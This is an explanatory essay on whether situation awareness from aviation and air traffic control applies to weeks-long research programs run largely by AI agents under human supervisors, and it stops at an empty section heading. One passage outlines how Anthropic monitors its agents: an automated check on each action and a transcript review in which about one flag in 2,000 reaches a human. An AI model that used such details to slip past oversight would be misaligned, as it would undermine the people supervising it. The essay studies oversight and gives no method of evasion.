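# Does situation awareness apply to slow-moving research programs?

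## What is situation awareness, and why ask whether it fits research?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's current knowledge of the parts of a changing situation that matter to their goals. The term belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them. People in that field use it to explain how a trained crew with working instruments can fly into a hillside, or why operators in one control room catch a fault that operators in another miss. AI researchers use nearly the same term, "situational awareness", but they mean a language model's knowledge that it is a model and of whether somebody is testing it.

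The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who proposed it in 1988 and published a full psychological model around it in 1995. She divides it into three levels, which are perceiving the elements in one's environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. An air traffic controller can go through all three in a few minutes.

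### One controller, two aircraft

Suppose a controller has fifteen aircraft on her screen. One is flying east, level at 33,000 feet, 40 nautical miles short of a point where two routes cross. Another is flying north, also 40 miles short of that point. It is at 29,000 feet, climbing to the 33,000 she cleared it to. Both fly at 480 knots, which is eight miles a minute.

Perception (Level 1) means knowing the present state of the relevant elements, which here are the positions, heights, speeds and headings, plus the clearance she gave. If she misreads 33,000 as 35,000, she fails at this level, and good reasoning afterwards probably won't make up for the error.

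Comprehension (Level 2) is understanding what those states together mean for one's goals. Her goal is to keep aircraft at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The two aircraft are a problem only in combination, because the clearance takes the northbound one up to the other's height and their tracks cross, which she can fail to notice even if she has every number right.

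Projection (Level 3) means anticipating how the situation will develop. At eight miles a minute, both aircraft will reach the crossing in five minutes. The northbound aircraft is climbing 4,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute, which takes four minutes, so it will level off at the other's height a minute before they meet. She has to act well before that, so she tells the pilot to stop the climb at 31,000 feet.

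The example depends heavily on its setting. Everything happens within five minutes, there are few elements, and the controller can read the true value of each one off a screen.

### From fighter pilots to control rooms

The idea is older than the definition. By most accounts, American fighter crews brought the term back from Korea and Vietnam, where they considered good situation awareness the deciding factor in air combat, the "ace factor". In a dogfight, the pilot who read his opponent's move and guessed the next one a fraction of a second sooner usually survived.

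In the early 1980s, engineers were replacing separate cockpit dials with integrated displays, and by 1983 the term "situation awareness" had appeared in the technical literature as a name for what these displays gave pilots. Endsley published her definition in 1988, and her 1995 paper became one of the most cited in the journal *Human Factors*. Researchers have since applied the concept to nuclear power plants, ships, operating theatres, power grids, cars and emergency response. They use it to compare displays, train operators and investigate accidents.

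They also use it to study automation, which is the use closest to research run by AI agents. When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it has to monitor the machine instead. People do this badly because their attention drifts, the machine often doesn't display what they need to know, and they no longer have the involvement that kept them informed without special effort. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

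### What situation awareness is not

People use the term loosely, for almost anything good that goes on in an operator's head, so Endsley's boundaries matter.

A mental model is lasting knowledge of how a kind of system works, as opposed to knowledge of its current state. The controller knows that heavily loaded jets climb slowly and that storms push traffic onto the same few routes. When she comes back from two weeks' leave, she still has her mental model but has no SA, so the colleague going off shift briefs her before she takes over. Endsley calls a mental model filled in with the current state a situation model, and she equates the situation model with SA. A trainee can read every height off the screen and still comprehend little, because he lacks the mental model he needs to judge which heights matter.

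Endsley distinguishes SA from the process of getting it, which she calls situation assessment. That process includes scanning the screen, querying a pilot and listening to the handover. Sensemaking, which means finding and revising an explanation that fits puzzling data, is also a process. The distinction isn't absolute, because what a person believes affects where she looks next. A controller who thinks the northbound aircraft is staying at 29,000 feet won't keep checking it. Still, people with different habits can reach the same picture of a situation, and even someone who scans diligently all day can end up with a poor one.

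SA is separate from the decision that follows it. The controller may foresee the conflict with complete accuracy and still make a bad decision, such as turning the northbound aircraft into the path of a third. She may also have poor SA and never notice the eastbound flight, yet everyone can land safely because she stopped the climb at 31,000 feet when the pilot complained of turbulence higher up.

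It follows that nobody can infer a person's SA from the results. Critics of the concept have long complained that investigators reason in a circle, inferring that an operator lost SA because he acted wrongly and then using the loss of SA to explain why he acted wrongly. To avoid this, investigators must establish what the person knew separately from what the person did. This matters even more in research than in a radar room, because a team can stumble on a result while badly misunderstanding its own program, or understand the program perfectly well and come up with nothing.

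### Why the question comes up now

A scientist who runs her own experiments gains much of this knowledge by doing the work, because she set up the run, watched it fail, and picked the next one. There seems to be little reason to ask whether she is aware of her own research until something else runs the experiments.

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a task. It can write code, launch a run, read the result and choose what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one indication of how quickly agents became usable for this work. The CORE-Bench test gives a model a published paper's data and code and requires it to reproduce the results by rerunning the analysis. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. But a benchmark doesn't measure how much of the research inside a laboratory is actually done this way. In March,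 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) complained in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most of the available data were benchmarks of this kind. They also said it was an open question whether people's ability to oversee automated research could keep pace with it.

Some of the missing numbers have since appeared, mostly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 17 September 2026 it published a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4 on a scale by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale, as described in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large chunks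 of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

If the figure is right, in about a quarter of this work a person states a goal and then supervises. Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

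The figures are self-reported, and the 26% deserves particular caution because Anthropic used Claude to assess Claude's own share of the work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then examined how each kind of task is done and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. This doesn't make the number wrong, but the direction is more reliable than the exact percentage.

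The same post also describes how the agents are monitored, which bears more directly on awareness. An automated monitor checks every action the agents take, usually within seconds and before the action goes through. A second system examines the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human, so machines do nearly all of the reading. The ratio doesn't measure how closely Anthropic's researchers follow their own research, because these systems check for dangerous behaviour and not for whether an experiment made scientific sense.

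A month later the company published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which is closer to a study of the people. It found that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The paper identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produce would take half the work week. Employees have responded with what the paper calls meta-work, which includes building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring their pipelines. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

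The study's agent hours are hours of computation and tool use, and the Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) rightly distinguishes them from proven useful work. An agent that runs all night in the wrong direction still adds to the six. Press accounts also disagree about the study's most striking number, though people are the slow part in both versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting on a person. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting, which is a different and much larger claim.

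The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

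The outside check also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid handing others a roadmap and promised the company's own analysis within weeks. METR was also measuring speed, so its doubling doesn't confirm the 26% or the 30,000.

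The division of labour described to METR may matter more than the doubling. Research at Anthropic still advances mainly with AI as an assistant. Human researchers remain in control of the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Because the agents don't yet do everything, the supervisors' knowledge still determines where the research goes, so it is worth asking what they know.

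A team at the Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute works in a similar way to Anthropic. It built a small open language model by having each researcher direct a swarm of agents. In the ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine core contributors rated experimentation, monitoring and deployment as more autonomous than the design of the architecture and the learning algorithm, which depended more on human judgment. Nine people rating their own project is thin evidence, but it fits the expected pattern, in which agents run the experiments while people make the choices that require understanding the results as a whole.

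These figures all measure agents, hours, tasks or speed, not what the people in charge know about the research they oversee.

### Three supervisors and 2,520 experiments

An invented case makes the problem easier to handle, but it needs three terms. A research program is a set of connected lines of inquiry that people pursue over weeks or longer to answer a common question. A line of inquiry is a sequence of experiments in which a person or agent chooses each experiment based on the earlier ones. A supervisor is a person who directs and is responsible for research in which AI agents run most of the experiments.

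Three supervisors want to know why a training method that works on small models stops working on large ones. They have opened twelve lines of inquiry. Agents run 60 experiments a day for six weeks, 2,520 in total, or 210 on each line. The supervisors meet once a week. Each experiment produces a report that takes ten minutes to read properly.

Reading every report then takes the supervisors a combined ten hours a day, including weekends. If they split the reports evenly and read only on weekdays, each reads for four hours and forty minutes a day. That is 58% of a 40-hour week, close to the half a week that Wilmers and colleagues estimated for real employees. Each supervisor would still have first-hand knowledge of only a third of the program. To know all twelve lines first-hand, each would have to read ten hours a day, seven days a week. The meeting can't make up the difference, because 420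 experiments finish between one meeting and the next, and an hour allows about eight and a half seconds for each.

This is a small program for a company with 30,000 agents, but the supervisors still won't read everything. They'll read summaries, which the agents probably wrote, glance at a dashboard, and examine a handful of runs that look odd. Summaries, dashboards, logs and notebooks are all external records, which hold information so that people don't have to remember it. The controller has some external records too, but she has only five minutes, while a supervisor who has lost track of line seven can spend Thursday afternoon reading about it.

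### Splitting the question

To answer "Do these three people have situation awareness of their program?", we first have to answer three other questions, and there's no reason to expect those answers to agree.

The definition seems to fit a research program in outline, because the program changes, it has elements, and the supervisors have goals that depend on them, but the details are harder to apply. Endsley wrote "near future" with flying and similar work in mind, and no screen shows the true value of some of a research program's most important elements, such as how well a hypothesis is holding up.

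It is an open question whether the psychological mechanisms behind situation awareness carry over to research. Endsley's model mostly explains why people lose track of a situation. Working memory holds little, attention goes to whatever stands out, people see what they expect to see, and experts get around these limits by matching what they see to patterns they already know. Human-factors researchers gathered much of their evidence from people under time pressure. Someone with a searchable log and time to read it may escape some of those limits but run into others, such as forgetting in week five why the team dropped an idea in week two. If the mechanisms do carry over, research groups can use several decades of findings about displays and automation. Otherwise, those findings don't apply, though "awareness" may still be a handy label.

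The existing measures of situation awareness may not work for research. In the best-known one, the freeze probe, an experimenter stops a task, hides the displays and asks people about the present and future situation. In a flight simulator, the experimenter knows the right answers. But the question one would most like to ask research supervisors is whether line seven is a dead end, and nobody knows that yet. It's also unclear what hiding the dashboard would show about supervisors, who can normally look at it whenever they like.

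## What does the model assume about time?

Endsley's definition mentions time twice, in "within a volume of time and space" and in "near future", but gives no duration for either. Readers who know that much of the early work concerned fighter pilots may assume the near future ends after a minute or so. Whether SA can apply to a six-week research program depends partly on whether that limit is part of the concept or only of its early use in cockpits.

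### What a volume of time is

In her 1995 paper, Endsley gives time three roles. One is the time left before an event occurs or somebody has to act. A controller with two converging aircraft needs to know that they will meet in five minutes, because knowing only that they will conflict eventually would help very little.

Time also limits which elements are relevant, hence the word "volume". People attend only to the part of the world that will affect their goals soon enough to matter. For now, the controller can ignore an aircraft that will enter her sector in two hours.

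Finally, Endsley counts how fast information changes as part of what a person knows about the present. Without knowing the northbound aircraft's rate of climb, the controller couldn't project anything.

None of this requires a timescale of seconds. The three supervisors of the invented program, which has twelve lines of inquiry and runs 60 experiments a day, have their own version of each. Their booking on the large machines may run out a week from Friday. Line eleven may matter only if line three succeeds, and nobody expects that before week five. The score on line four may be rising by two points a week.

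We can test this by slowing the controller's world down by a factor of 2,016, so that five minutes becomes a week. The two aircraft now move towards the crossing at about 440 metres an hour, and the northbound one needs five and a half days to reach the other's height. The controller still has to know where they are, see that the clearance will bring them together and work out when. Every part of the definition still applies, but she now has time to go home, write notes, ask a colleague and sleep on the decision.

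Although the definition sets no time scale, whether it applies seems to depend on how fast a situation changes compared with how often somebody has to make a decision about it. If the situation barely changes between decisions, a person can learn it once and doesn't need to keep track of it. It would be odd to say that a geologist has situation awareness of continental drift, and the three roles explain why. The continents move, but nothing the geologist has to decide this year depends on how far they have moved since last year. A research program that produces 420 experiments between weekly meetings changes far too quickly for anyone to learn it only once.

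### Two narrower readings

Some of Endsley's own framing suggests that the model is meant for faster-moving work. She presented the 1995 model as a theory of SA in dynamic systems, which she described as settings where people make many decisions in a fairly narrow space of time. That describes where she expected people to use the theory and isn't part of the definition, but others have set narrower limits on where it applies.

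Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist who studies attention in aviation, tied SA to evolving situations in a 2002 paper and separated it from static knowledge. The distinction resembles Endsley's between a mental model and a situation model, and most of a research program falls on the evolving side of it. The awkward cases are facts that change once and then stay put. The team dropped an idea in week two because the data were contaminated. By week five this is a settled fact, yet it belongs to the history of this program and not to anyone's general knowledge of how research works. Wickens's line runs between what changes and what doesn't, so it says nothing against slow change as such. (He returned to the rate of change in 2015 in connection with memory, where speed may matter more.)

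Lundberg (2015), in *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, is harder to reconcile with work that lasts weeks. He takes SA to be about "fleeting transient moments" of being aware of specific things, and to become important when people have to cope with real-time systems. On this view, someone can be aware of an object now and unaware of it a moment later. A supervisor surely doesn't hold twelve lines of inquiry in mind all week, so she can't have SA of the program continuously.

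But this may be less damaging than it looks. Lundberg anchors SA in the present because that is when people can decide and act, and supervisors have such moments too. When somebody proposes closing line seven at twenty to eleven on Monday, the people in the room need to have the right things in mind then, and what they had in mind on Saturday makes no difference. Lundberg also doesn't tie these moments to one timescale. He cites emergency work in which back-office and front-line staff operated on different timescales. In a crisis exercise he describes, participants foresaw what a power cut would do to the wastewater system and moved generators into place before the effects appeared.

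The term "real-time" raises the separate problem of whether the situation continues without the person. *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024) compares the control of aircraft, ships and trains. These differ in urgency, but in all of them the vehicles keep moving whatever the operator does. The paper contrasts this with word processing, where no more text appears once the typist stops.

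A scientist who took a week off used to come back to find her experiments where she had left them. Agents make research more like air traffic, because they keep choosing and running experiments while their supervisors are asleep. However, a supervisor can pause an agent in a way that nobody can pause an aircraft, and agents often stop on their own to wait for a person, as Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic. Still, of all the differences between a hand-run program and an automated one, the fact that work continues without the supervisor most clearly moves research towards the kind of work people invented SA for.

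### How often does a person have to look?

If a situation's tempo matters only in relation to a person's decisions, it would help to calculate how closely that person must follow the situation. Human factors has a method for this that is older than the term "situation awareness".

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist John Senders studied how people watch instruments. A pilot can look properly at only one of a panel's many dials at a time, so engineers wanted to know in advance whether a panel would require more looking than one person could do. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a study for NASA, based its answer on the sampling theorem from communications engineering.

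The theorem concerns a quantity's bandwidth, or how fast it changes. A quantity has bandwidth W if its fastest regular fluctuation completes W cycles per unit of time. Reconstructing its whole course from separate readings requires at least 2W readings per unit of time, roughly one for the rise and one for the fall in each cycle.

Suppose the direction of line seven, meaning how far its results favour the idea it is testing, swings out and back over 14 days. Its bandwidth is 1/14 of a cycle per day. Twice that is 1/7, or one look every seven days, so the weekly meeting is just enough. The queue of experiments waiting for a free machine fills up during the day and empties overnight. Its bandwidth is one cycle per day, so tracking it takes two looks a day, or fourteen a week, and the meeting provides only one.

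Checking the queue only once a week gives a false picture of it, not just a blurred one, an error engineers call aliasing. If the supervisors meet at ten every Monday and the queue is always long at ten, they'll conclude that it is always long, and may pay for machines that would stand idle every night. If the queue followed a 25-hour cycle instead, each meeting would catch it at a different point in the cycle, and the readings would slowly rise and fall every 25 days. The supervisors could spend a good part of the program looking for the cause of a slow trend that doesn't exist.

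The figure of 2W is also a bare minimum. If the weekly looks at line seven fell exactly halfway between its peaks and its troughs, the supervisors would see no swing, so two looks a week would be safer.

Senders and colleagues went on to work out how much time the looking takes. Let A be the size of the fluctuation and E the error that the observer can tolerate. A look then has to supply log₂(A/E) bits of information. They assumed that its duration grows in proportion to those bits, at K units of time per bit, on top of a fixed cost C for moving the eyes and for the shortest possible glance. The share of a person's time that one instrument takes up is therefore

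T = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

and the demand of a whole panel is the sum over its instruments.

Slow work differs from the cockpit in C, the fixed time each look takes. C is a fraction of a second for a dial, but for a line of inquiry it is the time a supervisor needs to remember what the line was about and where it stood. Suppose this takes ten minutes, each bit takes two minutes, and she wants to read the direction to one part in sixteen, which is four bits. A weekly look then takes 18 minutes per line, or three hours and 36 minutes for all twelve lines. If she looks every day instead, successive readings overlap and she learns no more in total, so she still spends eight minutes a week per line on information. But she spends the fixed ten minutes per line seven times, which raises her weekly total to 15 hours and 36 minutes.

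These numbers are invented, and only the comparison matters. Reading every report from one week would take 70 hours. If each line of research changes direction slowly, a supervisor can in principle keep track in a twentieth of that time. Checking more often than the pace of change requires wastes a surprising amount of time when it takes ten minutes to get back into the subject.

With an external record, only the recorder has to meet the minimum of 2W. If a dashboard logs the length of the queue every ten minutes, a supervisor who opens it once a week sees 1,008 readings and can reconstruct every daily swing. But she may still see a problem too late to act on it. If the queue jams on Tuesday and she opens the dashboard the following Monday, she learns of the jam six days after she could have cleared it. With good records, the bandwidth determines how often the machine must take readings,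 while Endsley's time left before a needed action determines how often the person must look at them.

### Where the sampling argument fails

The evidence comes from experiments in Senders's thesis, in which five participants watched six dials. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that their glances at each dial rose in proportion to its bandwidth. But Senders didn't record pointer positions together with eye movements, so he couldn't tell what people were reacting to when they looked.

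Participants in the dial experiments may not have been tracking bandwidth in their heads, because a fast pointer also catches the eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2024), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, repeated the task with a window that followed the participant's gaze and hid the surrounding dials. Without their peripheral vision, people no longer spread their attention effectively. Supervisors get no peripheral cue when line nine begins to drift, unless somebody has built an alert for it. They may be able to use the theorem to work out how often they should look, but the dial experiments give little reason to expect that they'll look that often without a prompt.

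Even for instruments, Senders and colleagues admitted that the simple theory describes an unusual observer, one who wants to reconstruct the whole signal. Most people with a job to do are "check-reading", or checking whether a value is still within acceptable limits. A check-reader looks again when the chance that the value has strayed outside those limits becomes too high, given the effort of looking and the harm of missing an excursion. The earlier data had matched the simple theory partly because every signal in the experiment had the same power and the same threshold for a significant deviation.

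Research supervisors are mostly check-readers too. They want to know whether a line of research still deserves its share of the machines, so two lines with the same bandwidth can need very different amounts of attention. Supervisors can leave a line alone for weeks if it swings widely but stays far from the point where they would close it, but they need to check often on one that barely moves and sits just above that point. The 1966 report allows for this with conditional sampling, where the time until the next look depends on the last reading, whereas a fixed weekly meeting gives every line the same interval.

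The argument fails most seriously when the situation changes abruptly. The theorem applies to quantities with a highest frequency, and a sudden jump has none, so no finite rate of checking can guarantee finding exactly when it occurred. On day 16, an agent discovers that the scoring code, which all twelve lines share, has been counting some wrong answers as right. It notes this in its report and carries on. If the discovery comes at a random point in the week, an average of 210 more experiments will finish before the supervisors next meet, and up to 420 if they have just met. This could happen however slowly the direction of every line had drifted until that morning. The supervisors need an alarm for events like this, and a better meeting schedule can't replace it.

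Sudden changes probably matter more in research than in most monitored processes, because a good experiment can change people's minds. A supervisor who plans her attention around slow changes in the evidence will manage uneventful weeks well, but she will be badly prepared for the results she hopes to get.

Another problem is that nobody knows the bandwidth beforehand. Engineers can measure how fast an altimeter moves over thousands of flights, but a six-week program contains only three cycles of a 14-day swing. No instrument measures a program's direction either, so someone has to judge it before anyone can count its cycles.

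Senders and colleagues based their arithmetic on a more general idea that still holds. People look in order to reduce uncertainty, which grows between looks because the thing itself may have changed or the observer may have forgotten what she saw. Senders and colleagues saw no reason to treat the two differently. Forgetting matters little for a pilot who glances at each dial every few seconds, but a supervisor who last thought about line seven eight days ago may need to look again even if nothing has happened on it.

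### Fast below and slow above

The program has more than one tempo, though this report has so far treated it as having one. In the same six weeks, an agent restarts a crashed script and three people wonder whether they have asked the right question.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two of the founders of cognitive systems engineering, described work of this kind in 2005 with their extended control model. It treats people and machines as one system that controls a process through several loops at once. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, applies this approach to driving. A driver corrects the steering, keeps her distance from the car ahead, watches for the exit and heads for a destination, all at the same time.

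In the model, these layers are called tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting. Goals pass down from targeting to the layers below, and feedback passes up and may lead people to revise the goals. The cockpit examples in the table come from *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the table applies the same layers to the invented program.

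| Layer | In a cockpit | In the research program | Who mostly does it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Adjust speed | Repair a script and restart the run | Agents | Every few minutes |
| Regulating | Reduce speed ahead | Choose the next experiment on a line | Agents | Every few hours |
| Monitoring | Monitor the flight path | Check whether a line still bears on the question | Supervisors, largely through summaries | Every few days |
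| Targeting | Head for the destination | Decide which lines to keep and what to ask | Supervisors | Weekly or less |

Automated research therefore moves quickly at its lower layers and slowly at its upper ones. So does flying, where the destination may stay the same for ten hours while the speed needs constant correction. But two pilots and their automation share all four layers in one cockpit, and the pilots can move between layers within seconds. In the research program, agents work at the lower layers and people at the upper ones, and the two groups may meet only once a week.

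Woltjer and colleagues give some reason to think that this separation matters. They studied airline crews in a flight simulator, 12 in one experiment and 10 in another. In the second experiment, the crews had an overheating engine, then a lightning strike that made the automatic thrust control unreliable, while a storm closed in on the airport they had just left. They had to maintain the right speed and decide where to land. Frequent and regular interaction between the layers was associated with good performance, and the analysis agreed with industry experts' ratings. But there were few crews, and the study doesn't show that the interaction caused the good performance. A crisis within one flight also doesn't show how often supervisors and agents should exchange information over six weeks. The study does suggest examining the interaction between layers as well as how well informed the people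 at the top are.

Hollnagel and Woods thought concepts like SA and mental workload were too concerned with what goes on inside one person's head, and their model was part of an alternative, as Woltjer and colleagues explain. Others have combined the model with SA. In Lundberg's framework, understanding the situation as a whole belongs to targeting, while recognising a local situation, and recalling an earlier plan for it, belongs to regulating. On that reading, anyone asking whether the supervisors have SA needs to specify the layer. Supervisors could know exactly which lines of research deserve to continue without knowing which run crashed last night, and this might work perfectly well.

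One can move between layers so freely only if the same kind of thinking happens in all of them. Allen Newell, a founder of both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, thought it did not. He sorted human action into bands by how long it takes. *Modelling Temporal Behaviour in Complex Socio-Technical Systems* (Burns, Hayes and colleagues, 2005) reproduces his table. The biological band, where neurons fire, lies below about a tenth of a second. The cognitive band runs from there to about ten seconds and covers simple deliberate acts. The rational band covers tasks that take minutes or hours, and the social band covers days, weeks and months. Each step in the scheme takes very roughly ten times as long as the one below it, and Newell held that each band has its own phenomena and needs its own theories.

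The controller's glance at an aircraft's height falls in Newell's cognitive band, and the five minutes spent resolving a conflict fall in the rational band. The weekly meeting and the six-week program both fall in the social band. If Newell was right that different theories apply there, a theory built on the controller may stop working somewhere between an hour and a day. This is probably the best reason, based on time alone, to doubt that SA transfers.

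The argument from Newell's time bands is not decisive. Newell worked out the cognitive band in most detail. He only speculated about culture, and the cognitive scientists West and Shaeen note that those ideas attracted little attention at the time. The program and the thinking about it also belong to different bands. The program lasts six weeks, but people think about it in much shorter episodes. A supervisor reads a report for ten minutes, argues about line seven for a quarter of an hour and spends Thursday afternoon with the logs. Each of these is a task in the rational band, as the controller's is. The connections between the episodes, through memory, notes and other people, belong to the social band.

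Burns and colleagues turned Newell's scheme into a method for describing computer systems, and added a rule that people in any band can usually treat the slower band above as constant and events in the faster band below as instantaneous. Neighbouring bands typically differ in scale by a factor of 10 to 100. In the invented program, an experiment finishes on each line every 4.8 hours and the supervisors meet every 168 hours, which is 35 times as long, so the rule seems to fit. The supervisors see an experiment as a point on a chart, while the agent that runs it treats the question behind the whole program as a fixed instruction.

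Other programs are slow at every level. If each experiment on a line of research is a training run that takes ten days, the line will produce four results in six weeks. The supervisors can then follow each result first-hand. This changes the problem of awareness, because they have few things to track and long gaps in which to forget them.

Where agents do make the lower layers fast, people lose information that they may not have known they were using. Burns and colleagues point out that people learn from how long an activity takes. A scientist whose six-hour run ends after two minutes knows that it crashed before she reads the output. She may also infer from a colleague's three-week silence that his experiment is in trouble. These cues often develop informally and are hard to identify. Burns and colleagues warn that moving an activity into a quicker band can destroy them and make the whole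 system less dependable. When agents finish sixty experiments a day and the supervisors read about them in one summary on Monday, the supervisors can't tell from the timing which experiments went smoothly and which took eleven attempts.

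## Do the memory and attention mechanisms carry over to work that lasts weeks?

Every part of the definition still applied to the controller when her five minutes stretched to a week. But she would still forget an unrehearsed number within a minute or so, and she would now have seven nights' sleep and plenty of other work between spotting the two aircraft and the moment they meet. Memory limits like this stay the same however slowly the situation unfolds. The definition of SA could therefore fit slow work even though the psychology behind it doesn't.

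### How the mechanism works

Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on SA, and mental models and goals as the main ways people work around these limits.

Attention is the first limit. With fifteen aircraft on the screen, the controller can properly read only one or two labels at a time, so most of what is displayed never reaches working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it. A trainee has to do all the remaining work there, and he soon exceeds its capacity. He has to hold two heights, two speeds and a clearance in mind, combine them to see that there is a conflict, and then imagine both aircraft moving forward while trying not to lose the numbers.

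An experienced controller avoids most of this work. She knows from her mental model which values matter, so she wastes less attention on the others. She has also stored many typical situations in long-term memory. When the screen matches one of them, such as a climbing aircraft about to cross below level traffic, she knows at once what it means, what will probably happen and often the standard remedy. Where she looks and which mental model she applies depend on her goals. What she sees can also change her goals, as when a flashing alert draws her attention to something she wasn't looking for.

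A supervisor with a searchable log and a free day to read it seems to need much less of the memory and attention mechanisms. To find out, we have to examine each mechanism separately.

### Attention over a week

Supervisors seldom have to take in several things in the same second. A supervisor who wants to compare line three with line eight can put the two reports side by side and study them for an hour. Attention still limits her, but over the week as a whole, because reading all of a week's reports would take 70 hours.

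Display designers have spent decades using colour, grouping and layout to help people take in more at each glance. A supervisor gains a little from that, but she gains far more from choosing well what to read. Goals and mental models guide that choice, so they matter more in her job than in the radar room.

Neglected information is also less likely to be noticed by chance in a research program. An air traffic controller may notice an aircraft she has ignored while looking at its neighbour, because both are on her screen, but researchers can't see what a report says without opening it.

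### Where does the picture live?

Some theorists place SA in working memory. Stanton, Salmon and Walker note in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that Smith and Hancock called it a subset of working memory in 1995, although Smith and Hancock also held that it arises from a person's interaction with the world. If SA existed only in working memory, nobody could have it for a research program. Twelve lines of inquiry, each with a direction, a history and an open problem, would not fit, and people would soon forget whatever did.

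In simulator research Endsley published in 1995, pilots could still report the situation five to six minutes after the experimenter froze the simulation. Working memory should have lost much of that information by then, so the pilots had probably stored it in a more durable form of memory.

Sohn and Doane (2004), in *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, directly tested which kind of memory pilots rely on. Sohn's dissertation, *The Role of Expertise, Working Memory Capacity, and Long-Term Memory Retrieval Structure*, describes the study's three phases. The first measured pilots' working-memory capacity. The second measured long-term working memory, the skill of storing information in long-term memory in such an orderly way that one can retrieve it almost at once. In the third, the pilots did SA tasks. Working-memory capacity best predicted SA among novices, while long-term working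 memory best predicted it among experts. The experts' SA depended on knowing how particular aircraft attitudes (the tilt of the nose and wings) go together with engine power.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) answered a range of critics and attributed their objections to misreadings of her model. She argued that working memory is a bottleneck mainly for novices, while experts rely on long-term memory to maintain the situation model. The pilot data show the same pattern.

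This answer seems sound as far as it goes, but the freeze lasted only five or six minutes, and a week is about 2,000 times as long. The pilots also had nothing else to do during the freeze, whereas a supervisor spends the days between meetings on other things, many of them easily confused with line seven. The freeze result shows that SA can outlast working memory, but not how much of it would remain after a week.

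The theory behind Endsley's answer is also disputed. She drew on the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who regards working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory, with attention focused on a little of it. Norris (2019) argues in *The need for a separate short-term memory system won't go away* that activated knowledge can't perform the computations that short-term memory requires, so people must have a separate short-term system. For example, activating one's lasting knowledge of the digit 5 doesn't record that it occurs three times in the number 5,525, or in which places. Cowan holds that a single system can do all of this.

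For a research program, it hardly matters which theory is right, because on either one, whatever a supervisor still knows about last Monday's meeting must have reached long-term memory. The expert pilots stored information there using configurations they had practised many times, and a supervisor may not have many of those. If she ran six-week programs back to back, she would finish eight or nine a year, and a busy controller probably sees more crossing conflicts than that in a week. Patterns do recur often within single experiments, such as a failing training run. But agents now look at most of those, so supervisors who start their careers this way may never build up the stock of cases that their seniors brought to the job.

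### Slow facts and stale facts

Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, endorses the concept but adds that the kind of memory people use is linked to how fast things change. The link makes sense because a value that changes every few seconds has to be held in working memory, since a lasting memory of it would be wrong almost immediately. If a value changes over days, a person can commit it to long-term memory and find it still true when she needs it.

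On this reasoning, a slow situation suits human memory better than a fast one. The direction of line seven is worth remembering from one meeting to the next because it swings over 14 days. The length of the queue rises and falls every day, so a supervisor should look at the dashboard instead of relying on memory.

Long-term memory has a drawback, though, because it can preserve information that is no longer true. The controller forgets old heights within a minute or so, which stops her from acting on them. A supervisor who learned in week two that line four was failing may still remember this vividly in week five, long after the line recovered. Nothing about the memory shows that it is out of date, so she may not check the line's status, as she would if she knew she had forgotten it.

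### What does looking things up relieve?

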